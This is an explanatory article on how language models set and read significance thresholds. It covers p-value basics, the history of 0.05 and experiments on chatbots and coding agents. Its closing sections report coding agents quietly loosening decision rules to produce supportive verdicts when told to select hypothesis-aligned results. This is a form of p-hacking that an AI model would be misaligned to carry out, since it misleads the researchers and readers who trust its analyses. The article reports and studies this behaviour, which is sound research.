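# How language models choose and apply significance thresholds in data analysis

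## What a significance threshold decides

A significance threshold is a cutoff, usually 0.05, that researchers use to decide whether a study has found an effect. If a number called the p-value falls below the cutoff, they call the result statistically significant. Scientists have argued about this practice for most of a century. Until recently only people made these decisions, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of them when they interpret other people's p-values, plan studies and analyze data. Researchers have begun to test how well the models handle thresholds.

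### One comparison and two errors

Suppose a school district wants to know whether tutoring raises test scores. It randomly picks 200 of 400 pupils to tutor, then gives all 400 the same test. The scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. The tutored pupils average 2.2 points more than the others.

That gap could be luck. Two random groups of 200 would almost never have identical averages, even if tutoring did nothing. Gaps due to luck alone scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1 point, which is called the standard error. The district's gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero. On the bell curve, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by luck about 2.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.028.

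In general, the p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if there were no effect and the statistical model held. If the model doesn't hold, for example because weaker pupils dropped out of the tutored group before the test, the p-value could be tiny even though the tutoring had no effect. Naimi (2026), in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context*, stresses that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind the test, not just the assumption of no effect.

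0.028 is also not the probability that tutoring is useless, though people very often read it that way. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that gave psychology students and staff six false statements about a single result with a p-value of 0.01. None of the 44 students marked all six as false, while 6 of the 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics did.

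To turn a p-value into a yes or no, the district needs a threshold, which statisticians write as alpha. With alpha at 0.05, it declares an effect whenever the gap exceeds 1.96 points. A false positive is declaring an effect that does not exist, and alpha is the rate at which this happens when tutoring does nothing. A false negative is failing to declare an effect that does exist. How often that happens depends on the size of the effect, so statisticians usually quote power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If tutoring really adds 2.8 points, the district's study has 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, which is the power researchers usually aim for.

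The district can make false positives as rare as it likes by lowering alpha. With the same 400 pupils, though, it pays in false negatives:

| Alpha | Smallest significant gap (points) | False positives per 1,000 studies of useless tutoring | False negatives per 1,000 studies of tutoring that adds 2.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.64 | 100 | about 120 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50 | about 200 |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 10 | about 410 |
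| 0.005 | 2.81 | 5 | about 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 avoids 40 false alarms (third column) but adds about 210 misses (fourth column). Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often tutoring programmes work, and the test measures neither. If the district increased each group to about 300 pupils, it could use an alpha of 0.01 and still have 80% power.

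The share of significant results that are wrong depends heavily on how often programmes work. If only 100 of 1,000 programmes do anything, and each of those adds 2.8 points, testing all 1,000 at 0.05 yields about 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones. More than a third of the significant results are then wrong, because an alpha of 0.05 limits the error rate only among the programmes that do nothing.

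Any sharp cutoff also separates results that are nearly identical. With a gap of 2.0 points the district's p-value would have been 0.046, and with 1.9 points it would have been 0.057. Calling the first result a discovery and the second a failure is a dichotomous reading, and such readings are often wrong. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017) point out in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one will be significant and the other not. A reader who relies only on the threshold would think the two studies contradict each other, even though both measure the same true effect.

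### How 0.05 became the convention

The British statistician Ronald Fisher made the 0.05 threshold famous. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he observed that chance produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard deviations one time in 20, and called it "convenient to take this point as a limit" for significance. According to *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* (Cowles and Davis, 1982), statisticians had been moving toward conventional cutoffs since about 1900, and Fisher restated their conventions in new units.

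Both people who apply 0.05 mechanically and their critics can find support in Fisher. In a 1926 article quoted in *Inappropriate Fiddling with Statistical Analyses to Obtain a Desirable P-value*, he allowed that others might set the threshold at one in fifty or one in a hundred, but stated a personal preference for 5 per cent and for ignoring entirely any result that missed it. Thirty years later, his view had changed considerably. Amrhein and colleagues cite his last new book, where he wrote that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances, and that a researcher weighs each case in the light of the evidence.

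Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the theory of the two errors, wanted instead a rule of behaviour that would keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run. They doubted that a single test could show much about whether a particular hypothesis was true. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared weighing the two errors to a court's decision. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on how dangerous released criminals are to the community. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, they wrote, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

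Naimi discusses two drug trials, both planned around an alpha of 0.05, in which a false positive would carry different risks. One tested low-dose aspirin in women who had lost one or two pregnancies. Aspirin is cheap, doctors know its risks well, and some had already prescribed it for this purpose for nearly a decade, so wrongly concluding that it works would do limited harm. Naimi argues that the trial could have tolerated a much higher alpha, which would have required fewer participants; enrolling 200 fewer would have saved roughly $1.6 million. The other trial tested tofacitinib, a newer drug whose risks include serious infections and cancer, against a form of spinal arthritis. Naimi would have wanted a stricter alpha for this trial because a false positive could expose patients to those risks without any benefit.

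That uniformity owes a lot to psychology. Science News' *How the strange idea of ‘statistical significance’ was born* recounts that between about 1940 and 1955, psychology textbook writers and publishers blended Fisher's method with Neyman and Pearson's into one procedure, without telling readers that the two schools disagreed. Journals then began to publish only papers with significant results, and other disciplines took up the routine. Students thus learned Neyman and Pearson's vocabulary of errors and power alongside Fisher's convenient 0.05, but mostly not the step in which the investigator weighs how serious each kind of error would be. Some fields settled on far smaller thresholds, but 0.05 became the threshold for publication across most of social and biomedical science.

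In 2014 the statistician George Cobb pointed out that the use of 0.05 was circular. Colleges taught it because scientists and journals used it, and scientists used it because they had learned it in college. His complaint helped prompt the American Statistical Association to issue its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) lists six principles, the third of which is that scientific conclusions and business or policy decisions should not rest "only on whether a p-value passes a specific threshold". They should also take into account study design, quality of measurement and outside evidence. According to the statement, practical decisions often require a yes or no, but a p-value alone cannot ensure that the answer is right.

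Statisticians have not agreed on what should replace the 0.05 threshold. Scientific American's *The Significant Problem of P Values* describes a 2018 proposal by 72 researchers to lower the default for new discoveries to 0.005, and a 2019 call to abandon statistical significance altogether, which about 800 scientists endorsed. Daniel Benjamin, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, also signed the 2019 call. There is therefore no agreed correct threshold against which to judge a language model's choice. A model that uses 0.05 is following the convention, and we learn more from whether it has a reason for doing so and whether it changes the threshold when the circumstances change.

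### Coding agents and runs

Some experiments ask a chatbot about a p-value, while others use a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs analysis code over many steps, reading files and checking its own output. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the usual workflow. A researcher puts data files in a folder, states a question and starts the agent. The agent inspects the data, tries some models, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. The instructions may specify every detail of the method or be as open as "find me something interesting". The paper cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

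A run is one independent session of a model or agent on a task, with no memory of other runs. Experimenters need many runs because a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt and data can lead to different analyses. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each carry out 20 runs on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each run went from research design to written conclusion without human intervention. Twenty runs can show a strong tendency but are too few to measure a weak one precisely. If an agent does something in 2 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

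### Four things an experiment can measure

The question of whether a model uses significance thresholds properly combines several questions that need different experiments, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest experiment tests how a model interprets a finished result. The experimenter gives it the tutoring study with a p-value of 0.046, for example, then the same study with 0.057, and compares its answers. The model doesn't choose or compute anything. If its conclusion flips between the two versions, it has interpreted the p-values dichotomously, as either significant or not.

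A model chooses a threshold before any p-value exists. To test this choice, an experimenter gives the model a research question, perhaps with facts about the consequences of a false positive or a false negative, and checks the alpha in its plan. A model could correctly explain why p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are nearly the same result and still write 0.05 into every plan, whether the drug being studied was aspirin or tofacitinib.

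The meaning of a p-value also depends on how many analyses were run. The district's 0.028 is valid only if the district chose that one comparison in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that studies a minimum-wage increase and can look at teenagers or at adults. If the increase affects neither group and the two tests are independent, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 in 9.75% of cases. An agent that reports only the group with the lower p-value will therefore report a false positive almost twice as often as the nominal rate. This can happen without bad intent if the agent sees the data before it settles on the analysis. Picking among analyses by their results until one is significant, then reporting it as if it had been the only one, is called p-hacking. Under the American Statistical Association's fourth principle, researchers should disclose every analysis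 they ran. An experimenter can check an agent for p-hacking by reading its logs or by giving it null data, in which the association under study is absent, often because someone has shuffled the values. Honest single tests on null data should be significant about 5% of the time.

The last step is the verdict, where the analyst decides from a set of results whether the hypothesis is supported. Neyman and Pearson (1928) warned in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* that tests "give no final verdict" and only help a person to reach one. An analyst with several estimates needs a decision rule, a stated way to turn the estimates and their p-values into a verdict. In an example from Alizadeh and colleagues, the hypothesis counts as supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant at 0.05. If only three qualify, the hypothesis is not supported under that rule,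 but it would be under a laxer rule that requires only one. Human researchers also differ at this step. When 73 teams analyzed the same immigration data in an earlier study, the share of supportive test results accounted for only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. An agent could therefore keep alpha at 0.05, report every estimate honestly, and still reach whichever conclusion its user wanted by picking the rule after seeing the estimates.

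## How models read p-values just above and just below 0.05

The best evidence on how language models interpret p-values near 0.05 comes from one experiment. Two of its authors, McShane and Gal, had already put the same questions to people. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious* (2016), they gave researchers summaries of invented studies, varied the p-value, and asked what the results showed. The researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, even when the question was simply which of two averages in the summary was larger. In *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), they found that statisticians also judged results by which side of 0.05 the p-value fell on, though somewhat less than other researchers did.

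People seem to learn this habit. In the first study, as quoted in *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), McShane and Gal report that undergraduates without statistical training were less likely to make these errors. Rao, Bye and Varma (2024), in *The psychological reality of the learned "p < .05" boundary*, used a much simpler task, in which people saw two p-values and pressed one key for "similar" or another for "different". Psychology graduate students were 1.8 times as likely to answer "different" when the pair straddled 0.05 (0.043 and 0.057, for example) as when it straddled another round hundredth (0.023 and 0.037). For undergraduates who had never taken a college statistics course, the ratio was only 1.07. Training is the more natural explanation, though Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the graduate students might have differed from the undergraduates before their training. These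 results don't show whether language models pick up the habit from published research.

### Three questions with one right answer each

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) asked twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude three questions in August and September 2024.

The description question is about terminal cancer patients who wrote daily about either their own blessings (Group A) or other people's misfortunes (Group B). After diagnosis, Group A lived 8.2 months on average and Group B lived 7.5. The model picks the most accurate summary: Group A lived longer, Group A lived for less time, there was no difference, or it cannot be determined. One version of the question explicitly limits every option to the patients who took part, and another leaves out that wording. The right answer is that Group A lived longer, because 8.2 is more than 7.5.

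The prediction question describes a randomized trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. It asks whether a new patient from the same population is more likely, less likely, or equally likely to recover if given Drug A instead of Drug B, or whether this cannot be determined. The decision question uses the same trial and asks which drug the model would advise physicians to prescribe. The only options are Drug A, Drug B, and advising that there is no difference.

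Each question came with ten different p-values, including the close pairs 0.049 and 0.051, and 0.099 and 0.101. The experimenters ran every combination 100 times and told the models to reply with the option only. They also tried adding two kinds of advice, for a total of 144,000 answers. In the earlier human studies, the nearest p-values on either side of the threshold were 0.025 and 0.075, so we can't tell from these data whether people's or models' answers change more sharply at the threshold.

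### How much the evidence changes at 0.05

McShane and colleagues count Drug A as the right answer to the prediction question at every p-value. The argument assumes a flat prior, meaning that before the trial every possible difference between the drugs, in either direction, seemed equally plausible. After the trial, the plausible values for the true difference form a bell curve centred on the observed gap of 8 percentage points, with a spread equal to the standard error.

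Drug A is better if the true difference is above zero, so the chance that it is better is the share of the curve above zero. The share below zero is a single tail. A two-sided p-value adds up two tails of exactly that size, so the tail below zero is p/2, and

chance that Drug A is better = 1 − p/2.

This probability is 0.9755 at a p-value of 0.049 and 0.9745 at 0.051. It is still 0.87 at 0.26, the largest p-value in the prediction question. A sceptic who expects most drugs to differ very little would get lower probabilities, but they would stay above 0.5 and be almost identical at 0.049 and 0.051.

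The two p-values could come from trials of nearly the same size. The recovery rates are always 52% and 44%, so only the number of patients can differ. With equal groups, a p-value of 0.049 implies about 300 patients on each drug, and 0.051 implies about 295. Someone who trusts Drug A in the first case but not in the second is basing that change on about ten patients in total.

### What the models answered

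The table gives the number of correct answers in 100 runs, first at p = 0.049 and then at p = 0.051, with no added advice. The description column is for the version without the limiting phrase. The last row is for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. McShane and colleagues added it in early 2025.

| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
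|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 1 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | 98 → 97 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 100 → 100 | 75 → 23 | 71 → 25 |
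| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 → 2 | 100 → 0 | 80 → 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 94 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 18 |

Ten of the original twelve models changed their answers sharply at p = 0.05 on at least one question. The largest change was on the prediction question, where the twelve models together chose Drug A in 98% of runs at p = 0.049 and in 29% at p = 0.051. Between those two p-values, the chance that Drug A was better fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. Almost all of the other answers were "it cannot be determined".

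ChatGPT 4o Mini chose Drug A 99 times at p = 0.051, which doesn't fit McShane and colleagues' statement that every ChatGPT version was dichotomous at 0.05 on this question. Its count fell to 18 at 0.099 and to zero at 0.101. Claude 3 Sonnet's count fell similarly, from 93 at 0.051 to 1 at 0.099.

Asking for a decision reduced the jump, as it had for human researchers. The twelve models together went from 96% to 58%. ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 4 Turbo recommended Drug A in every run, even at 0.101. They almost never predicted at 0.051 that it would work better, but recommending it anyway is reasonable because a physician has to prescribe something and can act on a best guess. ChatGPT 4o also did well at 0.051 but seems to have used a looser cutoff of 0.10, since it recommended Drug A 92 times at 0.099 and 36 times at 0.101.

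The Gemini 1.5 models did much worse. At p = 0.051, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended Drug A in 7 of 100 runs and in the other 93 advised physicians that there was no difference between the drugs, even though the trial showed an 8-point gap and the p-value barely missed the cutoff. The data don't support that claim, which is less cautious than answering "Cannot be determined."

The description question was easier. With the limiting phrase, eleven of the twelve models were right at least 98 times at 0.051, and only Claude 3 Opus dropped sharply, from 100 to 41. Without the phrase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus stopped reporting that 8.2 is more than 7.5 as soon as the p-value passed 0.05. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet still did well at 0.051 but were right only 33 and 31 times at 0.099. The phrase had made no substantial difference to people's answers. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks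 Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article from McShane's business school, describes the models as much less likely in general to get this question right at 0.051, but the counts show that for only a few of them.

Some of the errors have nothing to do with a threshold. With the limiting phrase, Claude 3 Opus gave more correct descriptions as the evidence weakened: 41 at p = 0.051, 56 at 0.099 and 72 at 0.101. In 258 of 6,000 runs across all versions of the question, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo chose the option that Group A had lived less long.

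Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude, scored perfectly on the prediction question at every p-value that McShane and colleagues tabulate, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest, scored zero at 0.051. ChatGPT 4o Mini beat the full ChatGPT 4o. I would not give Haiku much credit, though, because option A is correct in every version of every question. A model that ignored the p-value completely, or always chose the first option, would also get full marks.

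### Reminding the models about thresholds

McShane and colleagues expected the models to do better when reminded of the principles in the American Statistical Association's statement. One version of the prompts included all six principles, and another included only the third, which warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

Providing the principles mostly made the answers less accurate. On the prediction question at p = 0.051, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 100 correct answers to 0 with all six principles and to 17 with the third alone. ChatGPT 4o Mini fell from 99 to 10 with all six and to 13 with the third alone. These were two of the three models that had looked immune, which strengthens the suspicion that they had never weighed the p-value properly.

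Pooling the twelve models shows what the advice did:

| Advice in the prompt | Drug A at 0.049 | Drug A at 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 29% |
| All six principles | 87% | 5% |
| Third principle only | 73% | 13% |

The models became more reluctant to choose Drug A on both sides of the threshold. In a few cases the cutoff just moved. With the third principle in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose Drug A in all 100 runs at p = 0.01 and in none at p = 0.049. Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose Drug A, even at p = 0.01, where the chance that the drug is better is 99.5%. This removed the dichotomous reading, but only because the model no longer drew a conclusion from any result. Neither version of the advice changed the answers to the decision question much.

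McShane and colleagues speculate that the models may have given extra weight to p-values and thresholds because the principles mentioned them, but the experiment can't confirm this. Testing an unrelated reminder of the same length would have helped to separate the effect of the advice's content from the effect of adding text.

They also doubted that step-by-step reasoning would help, and o3-mini's results mostly supported them. Without advice, it went from 100 to 0 on prediction and from 100 to 18 on decision. Its descriptions were worse than those of every ChatGPT version except 3.5 Turbo. With the third principle, however, its correct predictions at 0.051 rose from 0 to 37, and its correct descriptions at 0.099, without the limiting phrase, rose from 16 to 87. So the paper's general conclusion that the principles don't help and arguably do harm is too strong for o3-mini, the only reasoning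 model in the study.

Changing how the result is presented might work better than adding advice. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistics. In one study, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. But another study in the review found more sudden drops in confidence with intervals than with p-values. McShane and colleagues gave the models only p-values, so they did not test whether a different presentation would help.

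### What the models gave as reasons

When the experimenters asked for explanations, the models tended to cite specific thresholds and statistical significance, as human researchers had. At a p-value of 0.049, ChatGPT 4o said the difference was significant at the conventional 5% level and so counted as evidence against equal recovery rates. At 0.051, it said there was "not enough statistical evidence" to reject the idea that the drugs were equal. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but these explanations are consistent with the counts.

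McShane and colleagues also ran a few trials with no p-value in the summary. ChatGPT 4o's output then included the objection that the summary left out whether the difference was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the habit is "deeply ingrained". I think it is weaker evidence than the counts, because the summary doesn't give the number of patients, and a gap between 52% and 44% could easily be luck if there were few of them. It's sensible to want to know how uncertain the gap is. The objection is still suggestive because it was about statistical significance, when the number of patients or a margin of error would have been more useful.

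### Whether the jump is a mistake

Seven models chose Drug A 100 times at a p-value of 0.049 but 4 times or fewer at 0.051. Anyone who thinks the answer to the prediction question can't be determined at 0.051 should think the same at 0.049, so this inconsistency is an error whichever answer is right. It is still fair to object to the scoring, because "it cannot be determined" is a good answer when the evidence is one trial of unknown quality, and even a p-value of 0.01 doesn't make it certain that Drug A is better.

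Readers of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog had a similar argument about the human version of the decision question, in the comments on *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*. One reader said nobody could choose rationally without knowing the drugs' side effects and prices, but conceded when another pointed out that the question asked only which drug would maximize the chance of recovery. The version for language models asks what to advise physicians and doesn't mention maximizing recovery, so the objection is stronger for that version. It still can't explain the jump, because side effects and prices don't change when the p-value goes from 0.049 to 0.051.

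Lytsy and colleagues object to the description question. They argue that because the study assigned patients to groups at random, a question about the difference between the groups is implicitly about what the writing exercise caused. In their view, a p-value can be relevant to that even within the sample, so a researcher who considered it was not necessarily reasoning badly. I find this more convincing for the version without the limiting phrase, but even there the options are about which group lived longer on average, and the summary gives both averages. Lytsy and colleagues do accept the human studies as a "striking demonstration" of dichotomous reading.

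Any rule that ends in a yes or no has to switch somewhere, so a follower of Neyman and Pearson could defend switching at 0.05. However, the questions never mention an alpha, so the models supplied 0.05 themselves. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, the cutoff should depend on how bad each error would be. If neither drug is the established treatment and they cost the same, wrongly picking A is no worse than wrongly picking B, so the drug with the higher recovery rate is the better choice at any p-value.

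I think the forced choice is a more serious problem. A model's confidence in Drug A could decline smoothly as the p-value rises, with the model picking "cannot be determined" whenever that confidence is below 97.5%. The share of its answers choosing Drug A would then fall from 100% to 0% at exactly 0.05, even though its confidence had hardly changed. The counts therefore show where a model switches, but not how differently it regards the two results. In free text, the same model might have written that 0.051 is borderline and that Drug A still looks better. This doesn't fully excuse the models, since so many of them switched at 97.5% and nothing in the questions makes that level of confidence special. Still, a jump of 100 points on a multiple-choice question could correspond to a much smaller change in an ordinary conversation.

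Sampling error is not a concern for the largest jumps. If a model never gives a particular answer in 100 runs, it would probably give that answer less than 4% of the time over many more runs. But the repeated runs can't show how far the result generalizes, because the experiment uses only two invented studies and the 100 runs in each cell repeat the same wording.

The scores also come from models that newer generations have since replaced. The models were released in 2023 and 2024, except for one from the start of 2025. McShane and colleagues doubted that larger models, more training data or more human feedback would fix the problem, and suggested that it might take a radically different kind of AI. McShane later speculated to Kellogg Insight that the problem could get worse as models imitate human text more closely. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three questions on later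 models, so neither prediction has been properly tested.

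## The thresholds agents write into their own analysis plans

In McShane and colleagues' experiment, the question included both the p-value and the possible answers. An agent that plans its own study has to decide what will count as support, and can do so before seeing any results. The most detailed evidence on how agents decide comes from Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment with Claude Code and Codex. An earlier draft of their paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, describes the decision rules in several runs.

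### The task

The hypothesis and the data come from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). The study gave 73 teams of human researchers the same international surveys and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the 161 researchers, 83% had taught courses on data analysis, yet the teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but more than 95% of the variance in the numerical results remained unexplained.

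The agents had a similar task. Survey respondents say whether government should be responsible for six things: jobs, health care, old-age support, unemployment support, housing and reducing income differences. An agent had to use all six outcomes, either separately or combined into an index. It could measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (recent arrivals). The agents also read in the prompt that an earlier published study had found no general effect, which may have made them more inclined to find none.

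In each run, the agent first wrote a plan without running any analysis, then had to execute the plan as written and choose one of three conclusions: support, lack of support, or not testable. The instructions listed what a plan must specify, including the countries, the controls and the statistical model. The list did not include a significance threshold or a decision rule, so the agent itself added any that appeared in its plan.

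Alizadeh and colleagues ran this task 20 times with each agent under each of three prompts, for 120 runs in total. Claude Code used Opus 4.7 and Codex used GPT-5.5. The default prompt contained only the task. Another added a belief about immigration, and the third added an instruction to select supportive results.

### Rules in the default plans

Under the default prompt, 11 of the 20 Claude Code plans and none of the 20 Codex plans contained an explicit decision rule. Alizadeh and colleagues give the Claude Code count as 12 in another passage, without explaining the difference. Codex still had to reach a verdict in every run, so it applied some standard, but no one could have learned that standard from the plan.

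The rules that Alizadeh and colleagues quote use the conventional 0.05 threshold. Under one, the agent would declare support if the estimated effect was negative and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. A standard 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. Another is the four-of-six rule described earlier, which uses p-values below 0.05. Neither agent used 0.10 to decide its verdict in any default run.

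This is only weak evidence that agents default to 0.05 on their own, because the instructions required 95% confidence intervals in the results, which already points to 0.05, and the task gave no reason to prefer another threshold. The more interesting differences are in how the agents applied 0.05.

### The same threshold in different rules

Six of the default Claude Code runs used a counting rule, such as the one that requires four of six outcomes. Two Claude Code runs and one Codex run used an either-or rule, which counts the hypothesis as supported if either the stock or the flow estimate is negative and significant. Both kinds of rule can use an alpha of 0.05 but set very different standards.

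Suppose immigration has no effect at all. Half of the false positives at an alpha of 0.05 are then negative, so each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being negative and significant. If the six tests are independent, the chance that exactly four of them pass is

15 × 0.025⁴ × 0.975² ≈ 0.0000056,

where 15 is the number of ways to pick four outcomes out of six. Adding the chances of five and six passes barely changes the total, which is about 6 in a million. The either-or rule fails only if both of its tests fail, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.975², or about 4.9%. That is nearly 9,000 times as often.

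Independence is unrealistic here, since the same people in the same countries answered all six questions. If a quirk of the sample makes people look hostile to unemployment benefits, it will probably make them look hostile to housing support too. The table therefore also shows results for a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of estimates, which is an invented but less extreme assumption. The last column assumes that the effect is real and each test has 50% power.

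| Decision rule | Passes with no effect, independent tests | Passes with no effect, correlation of 0.5 | Passes with a real effect, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of six negative and significant | 0.0006% | 0.4% | 34% |
| One index of all six negative and significant | 2.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Either of two negative and significant | 4.9% | 4.5% | 75% |

With correlated tests, the gap shrinks from a factor of about 9,000 to a factor of about 12, which is still a bigger difference than moving alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 makes in a single test. The strict rule would also miss a real effect about two times in three, compared with one time in four for the either-or rule (last column). A reader could not detect these differences from two plans that said only "significance at 0.05".

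The hypothesis doesn't settle which rule is right. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the human study had tested several hypotheses, because it combined two measures of immigration with six measures of policy support. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had not been looking for the best test of the hypothesis. That is a fair answer for a study of how researchers differ, but an agent that has to deliver a verdict must decide what the claim means. If the claim is about social policy in general, a rule that requires support from most of the six outcomes makes sense. But the prompt also spelled out the hypothesis as a greater stock of immigrants "or a greater increase in the stock" reducing support, and an either-or rule follows that wording closely. Such a rule is defensible if the agent corrects for having two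 chances to find support, for example by testing each estimate at 0.025, which brings the rate of false support back to about 2.5%.

By default, the agents rarely concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Claude Code did so in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, close to the 8 of 72 human teams that did. The average Claude Code run contained about 53 estimates, of which roughly ten were negative and significant. The average Codex run had about 18, of which roughly four were. Runs therefore usually contained estimates that could have been cited as support, and a lax rule would have produced many more supportive conclusions.

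### Telling the agents what to believe

The belief prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The task was otherwise unchanged.

For both agents, the mean effect moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. The share of estimates that were negative and significant stayed at about 19% for Claude Code and rose from 23% to 27% for Codex. Support verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

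Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the stated belief did not shift the verdicts, but their evidence is weak. The increase from 2 to 5 supporting verdicts could easily be luck, but an experiment with 20 runs per condition would usually miss a true rise from 10% to 25%. It could reliably have detected only a much larger effect, one that raised support to around half of all runs. The results therefore rule out a belief prompt that dominates the verdict, but not one that has a smaller influence. At least one other experiment has reached the opposite conclusion.

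One run shows how a prompted belief could tilt an analysis plan without changing alpha. In run 10 under the belief prompt, the agent's plan required the index of all six outcomes to be significant, but four individual outcomes only needed the expected sign. The agent then declared support at a p-value of exactly 0.050. The plan in run 10 under the default prompt required four outcomes to be individually significant, plus three of ten additional checks, and the belief run's results would have failed that test. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the belief run's rule as a weakened counterpart of the default run's. But the two runs share only a number, and default plans also differed a lot from one another, so the belief may not have caused the difference.

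The researchers say that people, unlike the agents, bend their estimates toward their politics. Their main evidence is *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which reanalyzed the human teams' work. It found that 11.9% of estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. These figures come from a one-tailed test at 5%, which a negative estimate passes by chance twice as often as the two-sided test applied to the agents.

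That finding is now in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, trace it to a coding error that effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted it. They find that the ideology effect is no longer statistically significant once the error is corrected. Borjas and Breznau dispute the robustness of this reanalysis in a published reply. Even if their finding survives, it concerns estimates, and the human verdicts show no such pattern. Of the 24 most anti-immigration teams, 2 declared support, as did 2 of the 24 in the middle group. It would be premature to say that agents are less influenced by their beliefs than people are.

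### Telling the agents which results to select

The third, much blunter prompt instructed the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Other experimenters have directly requested significant results, but this prompt included no such request and didn't suggest a threshold.

Claude Code's support verdicts rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18. Sampling error can't explain a change that large, since 18 of 20 implies a true rate between 68% and 99%. Codex's rose only from 3 to 5, which could be chance.

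The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, that used each kind of rule in the plan or the conclusion. Some counts in the paper's text differ from these by one or two.

| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, belief | Claude Code, select | Codex, default | Codex, belief | Codex, select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit decision rule | 11 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Counting rule | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
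| Either-or rule | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.10 used to decide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict of support | 2 | 5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Almost all of the runs kept the significance threshold at 0.05. Only one Claude Code run relied on a p-value of 0.10, and no Codex run did. An auditor who checked only the threshold would have found no problem with nearly all of these runs.

The estimates also changed much less than the verdicts. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0% in the average Claude Code run and from 23.4% to 24.7% in the average Codex run. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the instruction changed how Claude Code interpreted the results but hardly changed the results themselves.

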